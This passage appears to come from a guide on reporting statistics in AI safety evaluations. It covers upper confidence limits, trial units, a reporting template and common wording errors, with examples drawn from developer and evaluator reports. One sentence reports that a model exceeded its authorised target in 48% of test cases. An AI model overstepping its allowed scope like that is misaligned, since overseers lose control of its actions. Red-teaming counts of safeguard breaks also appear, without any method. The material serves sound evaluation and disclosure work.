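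Outside evaluators face the same choices. METR opens its summary of the Opus 5.5 tests with the two claims it tried to assess: that the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and that AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR adds that it did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. These short statements keep readers from treating the summary as an independent ruling on a threshold.

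Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a safety-testing company's public record of its tests, shows why reports should state the trial unit. In one set of red-teaming figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 of those people (26%) ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Treating the messages as independent would give a 95% range of about ±0.01 percentage points, which is far too narrow when so few people account for all the breaks. Readers can see this clustering because Gray Swan defines an attempt as one user message and publishes counts for both messages and people.

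### Reviews, standards and official rules

Kaur's preliminary review suggests that developers usually leave out the counts behind their harm rates. In nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator, presumably the four in 328 prompts from the Claude 2 model card. Even that result is hard to interpret, because none of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

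Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields that developers would complete for each kind of harm before a clean result counts as evidence of safety. Most of the fields, such as the trial unit and the number of responses per prompt, record facts that the developer already has. A few require new work, above all measuring the procedure's success rate against a reference model that definitely has the capability. Another field states the strongest claim that the design can support. When the concern is a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean run on AdvBench supports only an upper limit of 1 in 174. Kaur wants developers to report that limit instead of saying that they observed no harmful outputs.

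*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader standard for chemical and biological tests, under which model reports would explain what each test measures, how the evaluator ran it and how the result influenced the developer's decision. The last item matters because even a precise range needs an argument connecting it to safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that companies seldom explain why results that often look strong should count as reassuring.

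Official rules do not require a particular format for risk estimates. Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code, published in July 2025, lets companies express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another suitable form. It also calls for a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment, including uncertainty from weak elicitation. It does not set a confidence level, so a company can follow the code without publishing a range like the one in the constructed example.

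Conformal sets are barely used in this practice, and if any developer has published one for a dangerous capability, it is not widely known. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in deployment are an obvious place to start, because comparing them with what happened gives the past errors that the method needs. But OpenAI changed its simulation so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly make this comparison for the forecasts it had published for that model. When each release counts as only one trial, losing one is a serious loss of data. A developer that wants to build up calibration data should keep the old version of its forecasting method running until it has checked the old forecasts.

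### A short template

Eleven items are enough to report most success rates. The last column fills them in for the constructed example, in the version where four of the failures were refusals and the developer has the burden of proof.

| Item | What to report | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the range is meant to contain | Success rate over the whole task pool, with one attempt per task |
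| Trial unit | What counts as one independent observation | One task |
| Counts | Whole numbers, in the same unit | 3 solved out of 20 |
| Method | Its name, and whether it is exact or approximate | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) |
| Level | The coverage, and when the evaluator chose it | 95%, chosen before the test |
| Sides | One limit or two | Upper limit only, 34.4% |
| Dependence | How the trials might be related | Independent random draws, so no adjustment |
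| Elicitation | Model version, tools, attempts and refusals | Release version with standard tools; 4 of the 17 failures were refusals |
| Allowance for shift | How far real use may differ from the test | None; a distance of 0.10 would raise the limit to 44.4% |
| Threshold | Its value, and who has to prove what | 25%; the developer must show that the rate is lower |
| Claim | What the result supports | The test does not show that the rate is below 25% |

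A system card could print the result like this:

> The model attempted 20 tasks, drawn at random from the task pool, once each. It solved three (15%). The 95% upper limit on its success rate across the pool is 34.4% (exact method, one-sided, chosen before testing). This limit applies to the release version with standard tools. Four of the 17 failures were refusals, and if the model had solved those tasks, the limit would be 55.8%. The limit does not account for differences between the pool and real use. Company policy requires stronger safeguards unless the limit is below 25%, so the stronger safeguards apply.

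The paragraph gives the unfavourable figure of 55.8% because readers cannot calculate it without the number of refusals. If a summary table has room for only one entry, "3 of 20; at most 34.4% (95%, one-sided)" keeps the most important information. If the card reports several capabilities, it should also state whether the 95% applies to each limit separately or to all of them together.

For a prediction set, the counts are the past cases, and the dependence entry has to explain why the new case should resemble them. The earlier benchmark forecast could appear as follows:

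> The forecast for the next model's score is 40%, with a 95% prediction set from 26% to 54%. The set is based on the errors of 19 earlier forecasts, all made before the scores were known. The 95% is the average coverage over possible samples of past forecasts. If the errors are independent and come from one distribution, we can be 95% confident that this sample gives at least 85% coverage. The score of a model trained by a new method could fall outside the set more often.

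### Common errors of wording

A test that is too small to find a dangerous capability will always find "no evidence" of one. In its summary of the hacking tests on Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities, but how reassuring this is depends on how likely the tests were to reveal such a capability. A percentage given without the number of cases can have the same problem. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is clearly an improvement if the test had a reasonable number of cases, but the 0% alone sets no limit on how often Astra might still do it. The 95% upper limit on that rate would be 11.3% with 25 independent cases and 0.6% with 500.

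A better sentence gives the counts and the success rates they rule out: "The model solved none of 20 tasks, so its success rate is at most 13.9%, at 95% confidence." The evaluator can add that a model with a true success rate of 10% would solve none of the 20 tasks 12% of the time. An evaluator who writes "not statistically significant" should likewise give the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected.

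Many reports give a range without identifying the quantity it applies to. "15%, with a margin of 16 points" could describe these 20 tasks, all tasks of the same kind, or the model's next test. Phrases such as "within error bars" are just as unclear. Naming the quantity fixes this, as in "3% to 38% for the success rate across the task pool".

Choosing the confidence level after seeing the data can turn an inconclusive result into a pass. With three successes in 20 tasks, the one-sided upper limit is 34.4% at 95% confidence but 24.2% at 75%. A developer could truthfully write that the model is below the 25% threshold "at 75% confidence", and many readers would not notice the change. At 75% confidence, a model whose true success rate is exactly 25% would pass 22.5% of the time. The report should therefore state when the evaluator chose the level, ideally with a link to a dated plan.

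Another error is to treat a method's error rate as the probability that a particular result is due to chance. The GPT-5.6 card plots a band that should contain about 90% of the gaps between simulated and real rates if the simulation is perfect. The caption describes a point outside the band as having "less than 10% chance of being due to noise", then correctly explains this as the chance of such a point if the simulation were perfect. These probabilities can be very different. Suppose the simulation is perfect for 95 of 100 categories and badly wrong for the other five. About 9.5 of the perfect categories will fall outside the band by chance, along with at most five faulty ones, so about two thirds of the points outside the band are due to noise.

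"Guaranteed" is the easiest word to misuse, because it describes the method, not the model. "The model's success rate is guaranteed to be below 34.4%" is false, since an unlucky draw of tasks could have put the limit too low. An accurate version includes the conditions: "If the tasks are independent random draws from the pool, this method gives an upper limit at or above the model's success rate, as tested, in at least 95% of tests."
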